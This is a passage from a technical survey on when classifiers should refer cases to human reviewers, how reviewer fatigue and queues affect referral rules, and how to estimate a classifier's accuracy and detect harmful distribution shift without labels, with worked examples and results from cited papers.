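Which types of post reviewers should get depends on more than how close the average post of each type is to the borderline. Suppose every type A post does 0.1 units of harm per period. The classifier can remove them all, and a review would add nothing. Each type B post does 10 units of harm per period with probability 0.3 and 10 units of good with probability 0.7. The average type B post is clearly good, so the classifier keeps them all, at an expected loss of 3 units per post per period from the harmful ones. Reviewers should get type B, although a threshold on average harm would send them type A.

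Lykouris and Weng's rule refers a post if this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If type B posts last 20 periods, the loss is 60 units. With a weight of 0.1, the system would refer a type B post only if fewer than six others were waiting.

Reviews also produce labels, which improve later decisions about similar posts. A rule that considers only the current post undervalues these labels. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue, which has priority, for posts whose labels would settle whether the classifier should keep or remove posts of that type. This queue holds one post at a time, so that reviews done for learning can't use up the reviewers' capacity.

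They proved that their rule's excess loss, compared with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity, grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest post lifetime. With no reviews, or with a plan to review everything, the excess loss can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. The proofs assume that reviewers are always right, however long they have worked.

### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

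In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, carried the problem over to language models. Their system asks a model the same question 20 times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. The best policy refers a question if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − (cost of a referral / cost of an error)

This is Chow's rule, except that the cost of a referral now includes the waiting it causes. In the experiments an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. A question arrived every round, but the experts finished one in only 35% of rounds. With no waiting costs, the threshold would be 75%. For the final round, when a referral can't delay any later question, the formula gives these values:

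| Questions already waiting | Refer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |

Earlier thresholds are no higher, because an earlier referral can also delay later questions. Given these costs, when six questions are waiting, the system should accept an answer with only a one-in-four chance of being right. An organisation that finds this unacceptable has set the cost of an error too low or has too few reviewers.

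The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It gets labels only for referred questions, and only after the experts have answered them. If a few lucky answers make one level look reliable, a system that relies on average accuracy will stop referring questions at that level and never receive the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the labels so far. This estimate is lower when there are fewer labels, so the system refers more questions.

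They tested this on recorded answers from small language models, with simulated experts who were always right. On medical exam questions, confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, and even unanimous answers were right only 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. A policy that took the confidence at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best algorithm. That policy did much better on mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative.

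The method assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. If a shift lowers accuracy at a level where the system has settled on accepting answers, the system gets no new labels there, and its estimate stays high. Random audits of accepted answers would supply the missing labels.

An organisation can also control how many cases reach the queue. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies how much effort a chatbot should put into each type of task before a person has to deal with it.

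### How much reviewers tire

The vigilance decrement concerns people waiting for rare signals, but the accuracy of reviewers busy with a full queue can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues, in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which means more false alarms. This drop may not be due to fatigue, because time of day is not the same as workload. Cowley and Gale reported in 1997 that radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row, which probably means more missed cancers.

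Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions became less alike over the working day and more alike again after lunch, but this recovery was weaker late in the week. Similarity between versions is only a rough guide to whether a diagnosis was right.

Large declines in accuracy may be unusual in short sessions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* also examined the 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs for CIFAR-10H. Only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves, and nine of those had failed attention checks.

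### Counting the cases a reviewer has handled

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a method called FALCON that includes fatigue in the referral rule. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have judged in the session. Accuracy first rises as they warm up, until n reaches n_peak:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) · (n / n_peak)²

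It then falls towards a floor:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_mid is the point at which accuracy is halfway between peak and floor, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 cases, it gives:

| Cases already judged | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
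| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

Each referral adds one to n, the number of cases referred to the reviewer so far, and so changes how well the reviewer will do on later cases. A rule that considers one case at a time can't take this into account. FALCON therefore includes both n and the current case in the state, which is the information used to make each decision. It uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that gets the most answers right over the whole session. If a reviewer can make about 50 good judgements, the cases referred should be ones that are hard for the classifier.

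The policy also has a budget that limits the share of cases it refers to the reviewer, for example to between 55% and 65%. If the policy refers too many cases during training, the penalty for referring rises until it refers fewer. If it refers too few, a second penalty rises until it refers more. The budget applies to the session as a whole and does not model a queue, so it would allow a policy to send the reviewer 50 cases at once.

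Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on photographs from 100 classes. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, when the method was trained and tested on the same pattern of fatigue.

| Simulated reviewer | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

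FALCON's gain is large only if the reviewer tires. No people took part in the tests, even those in the section titled "Real-world Human Studies", which uses the same simulator with the performance decline from Cowley and Gale (1997) and images of colon tissue instead of mammograms. The simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every image at a given point in the session, whereas people in the camera-trap experiment tended to fail on the same images as the classifier. If real reviewers do worse on the hard cases FALCON leaves to them, its advantage could be smaller.

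### Inferring reliability from recent answers

FALCON needs a reasonable range of fatigue curves to train on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, from November 2026, instead trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, on the reviewer's record of right and wrong answers. The network receives the outcome of every case during training, but in use it receives outcomes only for referred cases and reuses the last outcome it received for the rest.

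The main test used simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. The figures are the combined accuracy of the reviewer and classifier.

| | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| New method, with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| New method, no feedback in use | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

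Nearly all of the gain remains without feedback. The network has mostly learned when in a session each worker tends to get worse, and could do almost as well using only the time elapsed in the session. Feedback matters more when a reviewer departs from their usual pattern, but it added at most about 0.6 points during a simulated lapse by worker 454.

The researchers also replayed the three workers' recorded answers, with gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The workers gave these answers before the method existed, and the researchers had picked these three out of 2,571 because their accuracy changed so much. FALCON was tested only on simulated reviewers, and this method on simulated reviewers and old answers, so neither test had a person judging cases that the method had referred.

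Tracking a reviewer's accuracy improves referral decisions only if that accuracy moves above and below the classifier's confidence. For example, a radiologist whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% should still get a case on which the classifier is 80% sure. In the paper's chest X-ray test, realistic drift in accuracy was too small to change any referral decisions over the week, so the researchers exaggerated it. The reported improvement is evidence that the method can follow large swings in accuracy, but it doesn't establish that radiologists' accuracy varies that much.

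Because feedback is selective, a system that has stopped referring cases to a tired reviewer gets no evidence that they have improved after a break. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for reviewers joining and leaving, and that chooses at random in a small share of cases. Every available reviewer then gets an occasional case, but some of the random choices are poor. Someone still has to establish whether the reviewer was right, which can take weeks for card fraud. By then, the reviewer's state on the day no longer matters.

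### People at a radar screen

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) ran an experiment with live participants, who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not by clicking on each one and following a decision tree. When followed correctly, the tree caught 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. The automated classifier used a simpler tree that caught 81% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 18% of the others.

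The first part of the study measured how performance changed with load. In each of 24 two-minute rounds, participants received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The computer assigned a random classification to any they left unfinished. The results fit fairly well with a simple model in which people complete about ten objects in two minutes and the rest are guesses. At a load of 15, this model gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

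The referral policy calculates the benefit of referring each object at a given load:

benefit = expected cost if the classifier decides − expected cost if the person decides

For every possible load, it picks the objects with the largest benefits and adds them up, then chooses the load with the highest total. A false alarm cost 8 in the experiment and a miss cost 12. With these costs and the simple model, the benefits for a doubtful and a fairly clear object are:

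| Classifier's probability that the object is hostile | Benefit at a load of 10 or less | Benefit at a load of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 0.2 | −1.1 |

An overloaded person still helps with the doubtful object but makes the decision on the clear one worse.

In the second part, a new group of participants worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under two policies, in random order. The comparison policy referred seven randomly chosen objects from every batch, a number set using the same load measurements. The new policy referred about the same number overall, but its costs were significantly lower (p < 0.00000000001).

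The p-value is tiny partly because every participant had the same batches, and the classifier's mistakes on the objects it kept were the same for everyone. The test therefore shows that the result would probably hold for other people, but it is weaker evidence that the result would hold for other batches. Kaza and colleagues plot the costs but don't state the average saving. In their separate computer simulations, the saving was at least 15%.

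Both policies used the load measurements, so the gain came from choosing the right objects, and the experiment does not show that varying the load helps. In the simulations, a policy that chose objects well but kept the load constant did almost as well as the full policy. The experiment also leaves out fatigue, since participants could rest between rounds. The load curve describes people who coped reasonably well, because the researchers excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of their tasks. This removed 10 of the 28 participants in the first part and one of the 15 in the second.

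A constant load is simpler to run than FALCON and needs no fatigue curve. An organisation could give each reviewer a fixed number of cases an hour, choose the cases where review helps most, and schedule breaks, which also stops the queue from growing. But when a shift in the data weakens the classifier, all the extra doubtful cases stay with it. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance whether to hold those cases, bring in more reviewers or let the classifier's answers stand.

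## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

An organisation may need to know within hours that a classifier has got worse, but the labels needed to confirm it can take weeks to arrive. Until then, the organisation has the labelled data on which it tested the classifier and a stream of new inputs with the classifier's answers. Label-free methods use both to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs, meaning the share it gets right. Every method depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

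### Why no method works for every shift

A classifier's accuracy depends on P(y | x), the probability of each label y given an input x. This can be learned from the old data, which have labels, but the new data contain only inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a method can determine any given classifier's accuracy on the new data only if its assumptions about the shift, together with the available data, leave exactly one possible P(y | x) for the new data.

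To prove this, suppose there are two classes, and relations A and B both fit everything the organisation knows. Suppose also that wherever A and B differ, a classifier chooses the class that is less probable under A than under B. It then makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true. But the organisation sees the same data either way, so it cannot calculate which error rate is right.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. Suppose a fraud classifier receives a single number x for each payment. In the old data, 90% of payments are legitimate, with x centred on 0, and 10% are fraudulent, with x centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier flags every payment with x above 2 and is right 93% of the time. In the new data, the values of x look like an equal mixture of the two curves.

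Such a change has two common explanations. Under label shift, the share of each class changes but each class looks the same as before, which here would mean that fraud has risen to half of all payments. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but a payment with a given x is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The mix may have changed because more customers are making unusual but legitimate purchases.

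| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent share of new payments | 50% | 26% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new payments | 74% | 86% |

Both explanations fit the old data and the new inputs perfectly, so a method that gives the right answer under one will be off by 12 points under the other. Garg and colleagues write that the two explanations give different error rates for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because of a sign error in their algebra. The two error rates would be equal if the old classes were equally common and the cut-off lay midway between the curves. The mistake doesn't affect the general result.

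An organisation usually can't tell from unlabelled data which explanation is right. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that types of shift are generally difficult or impossible to identify from such data. Researchers can loosen the assumptions somewhat. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together, as long as the remaining features keep the same relationship to the labels and those few features. This is still an assumption about P(y | x), and someone needs a reason to believe it holds.

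### Reweighting the old cases

If an organisation is willing to assume one type of shift, it can use importance weighting. This method counts each old case more or less heavily, so that the old data resemble the new:

estimated error = average over old cases of [ w · 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

The indicator 1{h(x) ≠ y} is 1 when the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The weight w is p_new(x) / p_old(x) under covariate shift and p_new(y) / p_old(y) under label shift.

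Suppose 80% of a hospital's old scans came from scanner A, on which its classifier is 95% accurate, and 20% came from scanner B, on which it is 80% accurate, so its overall accuracy was 92%. If the new scans are split equally, each old scan from A gets a weight of 0.625 and each from B a weight of 2.5, and the estimated accuracy is 87.5%. If the hospital buys a third scanner, the method cannot estimate the classifier's accuracy on its scans, because there are no old scans from that machine to reweight.

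To estimate accuracy under label shift, the organisation needs the new share of each class, which it can infer from the classifier's answers. The classifier in the running example raises 585 flags a day when 100 items are positive. If it starts raising 755 and its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, there must be 300 positives, of which it misses 30. But a fall in specificity from 95% to 93.3% would also produce 755 flags, with still 100 positives and 10 misses. Reviewers could tell the difference, because they would uphold about 270 flags if positives had increased and 90 if specificity had fallen.

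### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence in its own answers. If the average is 91%, the estimated accuracy is 91%. This estimate is correct if the scores are calibrated on the new data, which calibration on the old data does not guarantee. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that detectors tend to become overconfident when radar echoes change, so average confidence overestimates their accuracy.

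A common correction, called difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on the old data and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If accuracy was 90% on the old data and average confidence has dropped from 95% to 91%, the estimate is 86%. This corrects for any overconfidence the classifier already had on the old data, but not for any added by the shift to new data.

Zang and colleagues instead compare the detector's outputs with the share of each class in its training data. If 10% of training cases were targets and the true share is still 10%, a detector that now reports targets in 30% of cases must be wrong in at least a fifth of them. The method beat earlier label-free estimates on their radar data. During a real surge in fraud, however, it would count many correct flags as errors.

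### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which counts low scores instead of averaging all of them. It works in two steps:

1. On labelled old data that the classifier was not trained on, choose a threshold so that the share of scores below it equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On the new data, take the share of scores below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

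Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on the old data. The organisation sets the threshold so that 10% of the old scores fall below it. If 18% of the new scores fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 82%.

ATC's threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Of 10,000 old cases, 1,000 score below it, but perhaps only 600 of these are wrong. The other 400 are correct, but 400 wrong answers score above the threshold, so the number of cases below it still equals the total number of errors. ATC's estimate is accurate on new data if these two groups are also equal in size there.

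Accuracy estimates made without labels may miss a change in what counts as a correct decision. Suppose a platform bans a kind of post that it used to allow and that makes up 20% of its stream. The classifier was right to clear these posts before the ban, but it still clears them with the same high confidence and is now wrong every time. The posts and the scores have not changed, so 10% of scores still fall below the threshold and the estimated accuracy stays at 90%, while the true accuracy is 70%. No method that uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs could detect this drop.

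ATC can also fail when the rules stay the same. Garg and colleagues proved that it works in a simple setting where a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature and the only change is how often that feature misleads it. But if the new cases also lie closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Agreement between two models

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data from a different random starting point. The estimated error rate is the share of new cases on which the two models disagree. This method does not require confidence scores on the new data, but it doubles the computing time for training.

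The method's weakness is that two models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and each model is wrong on 20% of new cases. If both are wrong on the same 15%, each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they disagree on only 10% and the estimated error is half the true error. With two classes and equally accurate models, the estimate is right only if exactly half of each model's mistakes are shared. Garg and colleagues found that on a set of Amazon reviews, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for ATC.

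### A bound from a model trained to disagree

A second model can also be useful if its job is to disagree. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a "critic" that gives the same answers as the classifier on the old data but contradicts it as often as possible on the new data. If even the critic can't find much to contradict, the classifier's accuracy can't have fallen far. The result is an upper limit on the error, not a best guess:

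new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + sampling term

The sampling term allows for chance. With n_old old cases and n_new new ones, it equals

√[ (n_old + 4 · n_new) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new) ]

where δ is the probability with which the organisation will accept that the bound fails. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ at 1%, the term is 3.4 percentage points. If the old error was 10% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 15% of new cases and 2% of old ones, the new error is at most 26.4%, so accuracy is at least 73.6%.

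The bound assumes that the true labels do not disagree with the classifier more than the critic does, and that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. The platform's new rule would violate the second assumption. Because the new posts look just like the old ones, the critic couldn't disagree with the classifier on one set and agree with it on the other, so the bound would put accuracy at about 87% or more when the actual accuracy was 70%.

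Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that the critic is often too pessimistic. Where old and new cases overlap, training pushes it to agree with the classifier on old cases and disagree on similar new ones. Their version trains another model to tell old cases from new ones, and gives less weight to disagreement on new cases that look old. They compared it with other methods on various image datasets and one set of online comments.

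| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Estimates no higher than true accuracy | Average excess when an estimate was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Original bound | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| Overlap-aware bound | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

ATC was closest on average, but overestimated accuracy in 71% of the tests. An organisation that mainly fears trusting a failing classifier might therefore prefer either bound, although both will underestimate the accuracy of many sound classifiers. The overlap-aware bound failed in about 7% of tests, even though δ was 1%. The table leaves out classifiers trained to ignore differences between old and new data, for which this bound failed in 27% of tests. Such training can make the method underestimate how much the two datasets differ.

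### Errors by type of shift

The size of the error depends heavily on the type of shift. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) tested several estimates on images, text and a network of research papers. Their own method uses logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities, because the conversion discards some information.

ALSA places a set of learned reference points, or anchors, among the logits of the old data. An anchor near mostly correct answers raises the estimated chance that a nearby case is right, and an anchor near mostly wrong answers lowers it. For logits z, the estimate is

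P(correct) = sigmoid( Σ p · exp(−v² · d²) )

The sum is over all anchors, p is an anchor's strength (positive or negative), d is its distance from z, and v sets how quickly its influence fades. The sigmoid function turns the total into a probability. The average of these probabilities over all new cases is the estimated accuracy. If a case is far from every anchor, ALSA gives it the probability of a random guess.

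The table shows the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| What changed | Test data | Average confidence | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected again | CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mix of subpopulations | Amazon reviews | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Artificial blur, noise and similar faults | CIFAR-10C | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Source of the images | Office-31 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
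| Passage of time | Research papers | 9.1 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

ATC did well on the re-collected and corrupted images but was useless on Office-31. ALSA was more consistent, though ATC beat it on the corrupted images. ALSA assumes that predictions whose logits fall in a given region are right as often as they used to be, so it would also miss the platform's rule change.

An estimate can be close to true accuracy on average and still fail to track changes in it. For one type of network on the research papers, ATC was off by 25 points on average, but its estimates correlated at 0.98 with true accuracy across the years. For another, ALSA was off by only 2 points, but the correlation was 0.46. An organisation that wants to know whether accuracy has fallen could learn more from a biased estimate that tracks true accuracy than from one that is close on average but tracks it poorly.

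Accuracy on new subpopulations is hard to estimate with almost every method. Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on broad categories of objects or animals, then tested them on kinds that belonged to those categories but were missing from the training data. On one such dataset, Nonliving-26, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 10 points for familiar kinds and 18 for new ones. For the average confidence method, the error rose from 16 points to 30. A classifier that has learned "vehicle" from cars and buses may put a tractor in the wrong category with full confidence, and the old data contain no tractors with which to measure how often this happens.

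### A foundation model as outside evidence

All the estimates so far rely on the classifier or on models trained with the same data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a foundation model, a general model trained on very large and varied data. The foundation model is mainly CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

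Their method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's outputs so that its confidence is comparable with the classifier's. It then blends the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. If the classifier's confidence is 90% and CLIP's is 60%, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. FRAP uses the blend in place of the missing label and scores each case by how well the classifier's probabilities match it. Like ATC, it then counts the scores below a threshold. The errors below are again in percentage points.

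| Test data | Average confidence | ATC | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs collected again | 11.5 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 9.0 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 22.1 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Average over 18 test sets | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Compared with ATC, FRAP improved most on the CIFAR photographs. It also had smaller errors on new subpopulations, but larger ones on familiar subpopulations. When the researchers replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the average error was 8.1, so most of the improvement over ATC came from CLIP. But the best method without a foundation model, which compares distributions of predictions, had an average error of 6.7, almost as low as FRAP's. FRAP also needs a foundation model suited to the subject. One exists for everyday photographs, but a bank may have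 none for its payment records.

The two tables give errors of 1.3 and 12.0 points for ATC on newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, while Garg and colleagues reported about 3. Li and colleagues included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the gap. Because published errors vary this much, an organisation can't use one as the margin of error for its own classifier.

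### Population change mixed with data faults

These tests mostly change one thing at a time. In a working system, the population can change and the data pipeline can break at the same time. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied this with a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the system may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

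The researchers simulated both situations and compared two estimation methods. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Their version of optimal transport, which pairs each new case with a similar old one and gives it the old case's label, assumes that the system now records the same people differently. The table shows each method's average error in estimating F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

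| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had not changed worked better.

Leest and colleagues propose getting evidence about the cause from the pipeline itself. Many systems record whether a match succeeded or when they last updated a feature. The organisation can use these records to reproduce the fault in its old labelled data, then reweight that data using only features that the fault did not affect. It then runs the classifier on the altered data and counts the mistakes. In the subscriber test with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when the researchers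 assumed no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the combined method.

The faults in these tests were simulated, and the main results assume that the organisation has identified all of them. The estimates were worse when it had missed some. In a twelve-week demonstration, the combined method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The drop was already in the original data, and the researchers could not establish its cause. The true labels would have arrived 37 days later.

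### What remains hard to detect

When positives are rare, overall accuracy also hides the errors that matter most. In the running example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% doubles the misses but lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Even the smallest average estimation error that Garg and colleagues reported for ATC, 0.4 points, is four times that drop.

Estimating each class separately helps somewhat. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives ATC a different threshold for each class. In one test on altered CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average error in estimating class-level performance from 17.1 to 8.5 points, which is still nearly as large as the fall in sensitivity in the example.

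Other methods measure how a classifier spreads its answers over the classes, because when the data shifts it may confidently put nearly everything into a few of them. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* and found that those combining confidence with this spread were generally the most reliable. They acknowledge that these measures may struggle when the classes are severely unbalanced. A fraud or moderation stream with 1% positives is this unbalanced, so a working classifier should put nearly everything into one class.

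A small labelled sample often gives better evidence about overall accuracy. If true accuracy is 85%, checking 20 random cases gives an average error of about 6.4 points, roughly the same as FRAP's average across its test sets. Matching an average error of 2 points takes about 200 cases. The sample requires no assumption about the type of shift, and it would reveal the platform's rule change as long as the reviewers applied the new rule. However, it gives little information about rare positives, because 20 random items from the running example would contain none about four times in five.

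## Using an accuracy estimate to trigger a handover

Suppose a bank's label-free estimate of its fraud classifier's accuracy falls from 93% to 89% in a week. The accuracy may really have fallen, or the change may come from chance or a false assumption in the method. Even a real fall may be too small to justify giving analysts 10,000 payments a day. The bank needs a trigger, a rule set in advance that determines when such estimates lead to an alarm or a handover.

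### From estimate to alarm

The bank must decide how many cases to collect before each test. A large batch reduces the effect of chance but delays the decision. In tests on aerial photographs, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches generally improved detection, though the gain varied with the tool and the classifier. Small batches can also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not shifted. The population stability index, a common measure of how far a variable's distribution has moved, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. A stream of 10,000 items a day supplies 200 in about half an hour, so the wait for a larger batch is mainly a problem for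 small streams and subgroups.

The bank must also decide how large a drop in accuracy to tolerate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a method that raises an alarm only if the error rate exceeds its old level by more than a set amount, such as five percentage points. Many older drift detectors react to any change in the inputs, harmful or not. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that estimates radio channels. A monitor that estimated the model's errors raised an alarm in 82% of harmful periods and 9% of harmless ones. Averaging over five periods changed these figures to 96% and 8%. It also raised two drift detectors' alarm rates in harmless periods to 60% and 53%, because a harmless shift that persists is easier to detect with more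 data.

Looking at the inputs cannot replace measuring the classifier's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in three ways. Moving the digits within the image looked the least serious to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier's performance.

Finally, the test has to account for being repeated. If a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year with no shift. A sequential test uses wider margins to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period below a limit, however often someone checks.

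### Disagreement above a reference level

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a method called D3M. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, it measures how often a model that fits the old data can contradict the classifier on new cases. The method has three steps:

1. Train the classifier so that its last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case.
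2. Draw a batch of old cases, sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers, and record how often the most contrary set disagrees with the classifier. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it falls among the top 10% of the recorded values.

If 900 of the 1,000 recorded values are below 14%, for example, a new batch with a value of 15% raises an alarm.

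D3M is designed to raise a false alarm on about 10% of batches when the data have not changed. For an idealised version with two classes, Nguyen and colleagues proved that the false alarm rate stays close to this limit under harmless shifts too, and that a large enough batch will reveal many harmful shifts. The proofs assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. One kind of harmful shift does not raise the maximum disagreement, and D3M detects it hardly more often than it raises false alarms, whatever the batch size.

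The table shows how often the method detected three shifts that were known to be harmful.

| Cases in the batch | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose settings that worked well on the shifts they were testing, and counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on unchanged data was below 10%. An organisation can check its false-alarm rate in the same way, but it can't tune its settings to a shift that hasn't happened yet.

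Nguyen and colleagues also used records from seven hospitals to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Performance barely changed over the years, and the method raised few alarms. It did raise alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to enough patients over 85.

### Requiring evidence that the classifier is still good

D3M assumes that the classifier is fine until the data suggest otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated margin, and gives the verdict "suitable" only if the data are strong evidence against this. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which can mean either that the classifier is worse or that the batch was too small.

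The method calculates 12 signals for each case, such as the classifier's highest confidence and the gap between its top two classes. A simple model fitted to old labelled cases uses these signals to estimate the probability that the classifier is right. A statistical test then compares the average probability on new cases with the average on a labelled test set.

The guarantee limits wrong all-clears, not false alarms. At a 5% level, a classifier that has lost more than the margin should receive the verdict "suitable" at most 5% of the time. This holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the new data, or if the organisation knows by how much they are off and corrects the margin:

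corrected margin = margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on new data

Suppose the margin is five points, and the method overestimates accuracy by one point on the test data and four on the new data. The corrected margin is two points, because the overestimate is three points larger on the new data. In practice, the guarantee requires some labels for the new data, because the overestimate can't be measured without them.

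Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons on satellite images, with a margin of zero and no correction. The method never gave a wrong all-clear when accuracy had fallen by more than three points. However, the comparisons reused 46 sets of images and three trained classifiers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. A margin of zero is also impractical for monitoring, because a classifier whose accuracy had not changed would get an inconclusive verdict about 95% of the time. An organisation has to tolerate some loss of accuracy if it wants sound classifiers to pass.

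### Following estimated errors case by case

The two methods above test one batch at a time. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, update their test with every case. They train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error, and use older labelled data to choose a threshold above which a predicted error counts as high. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases whose predicted error is above the threshold.

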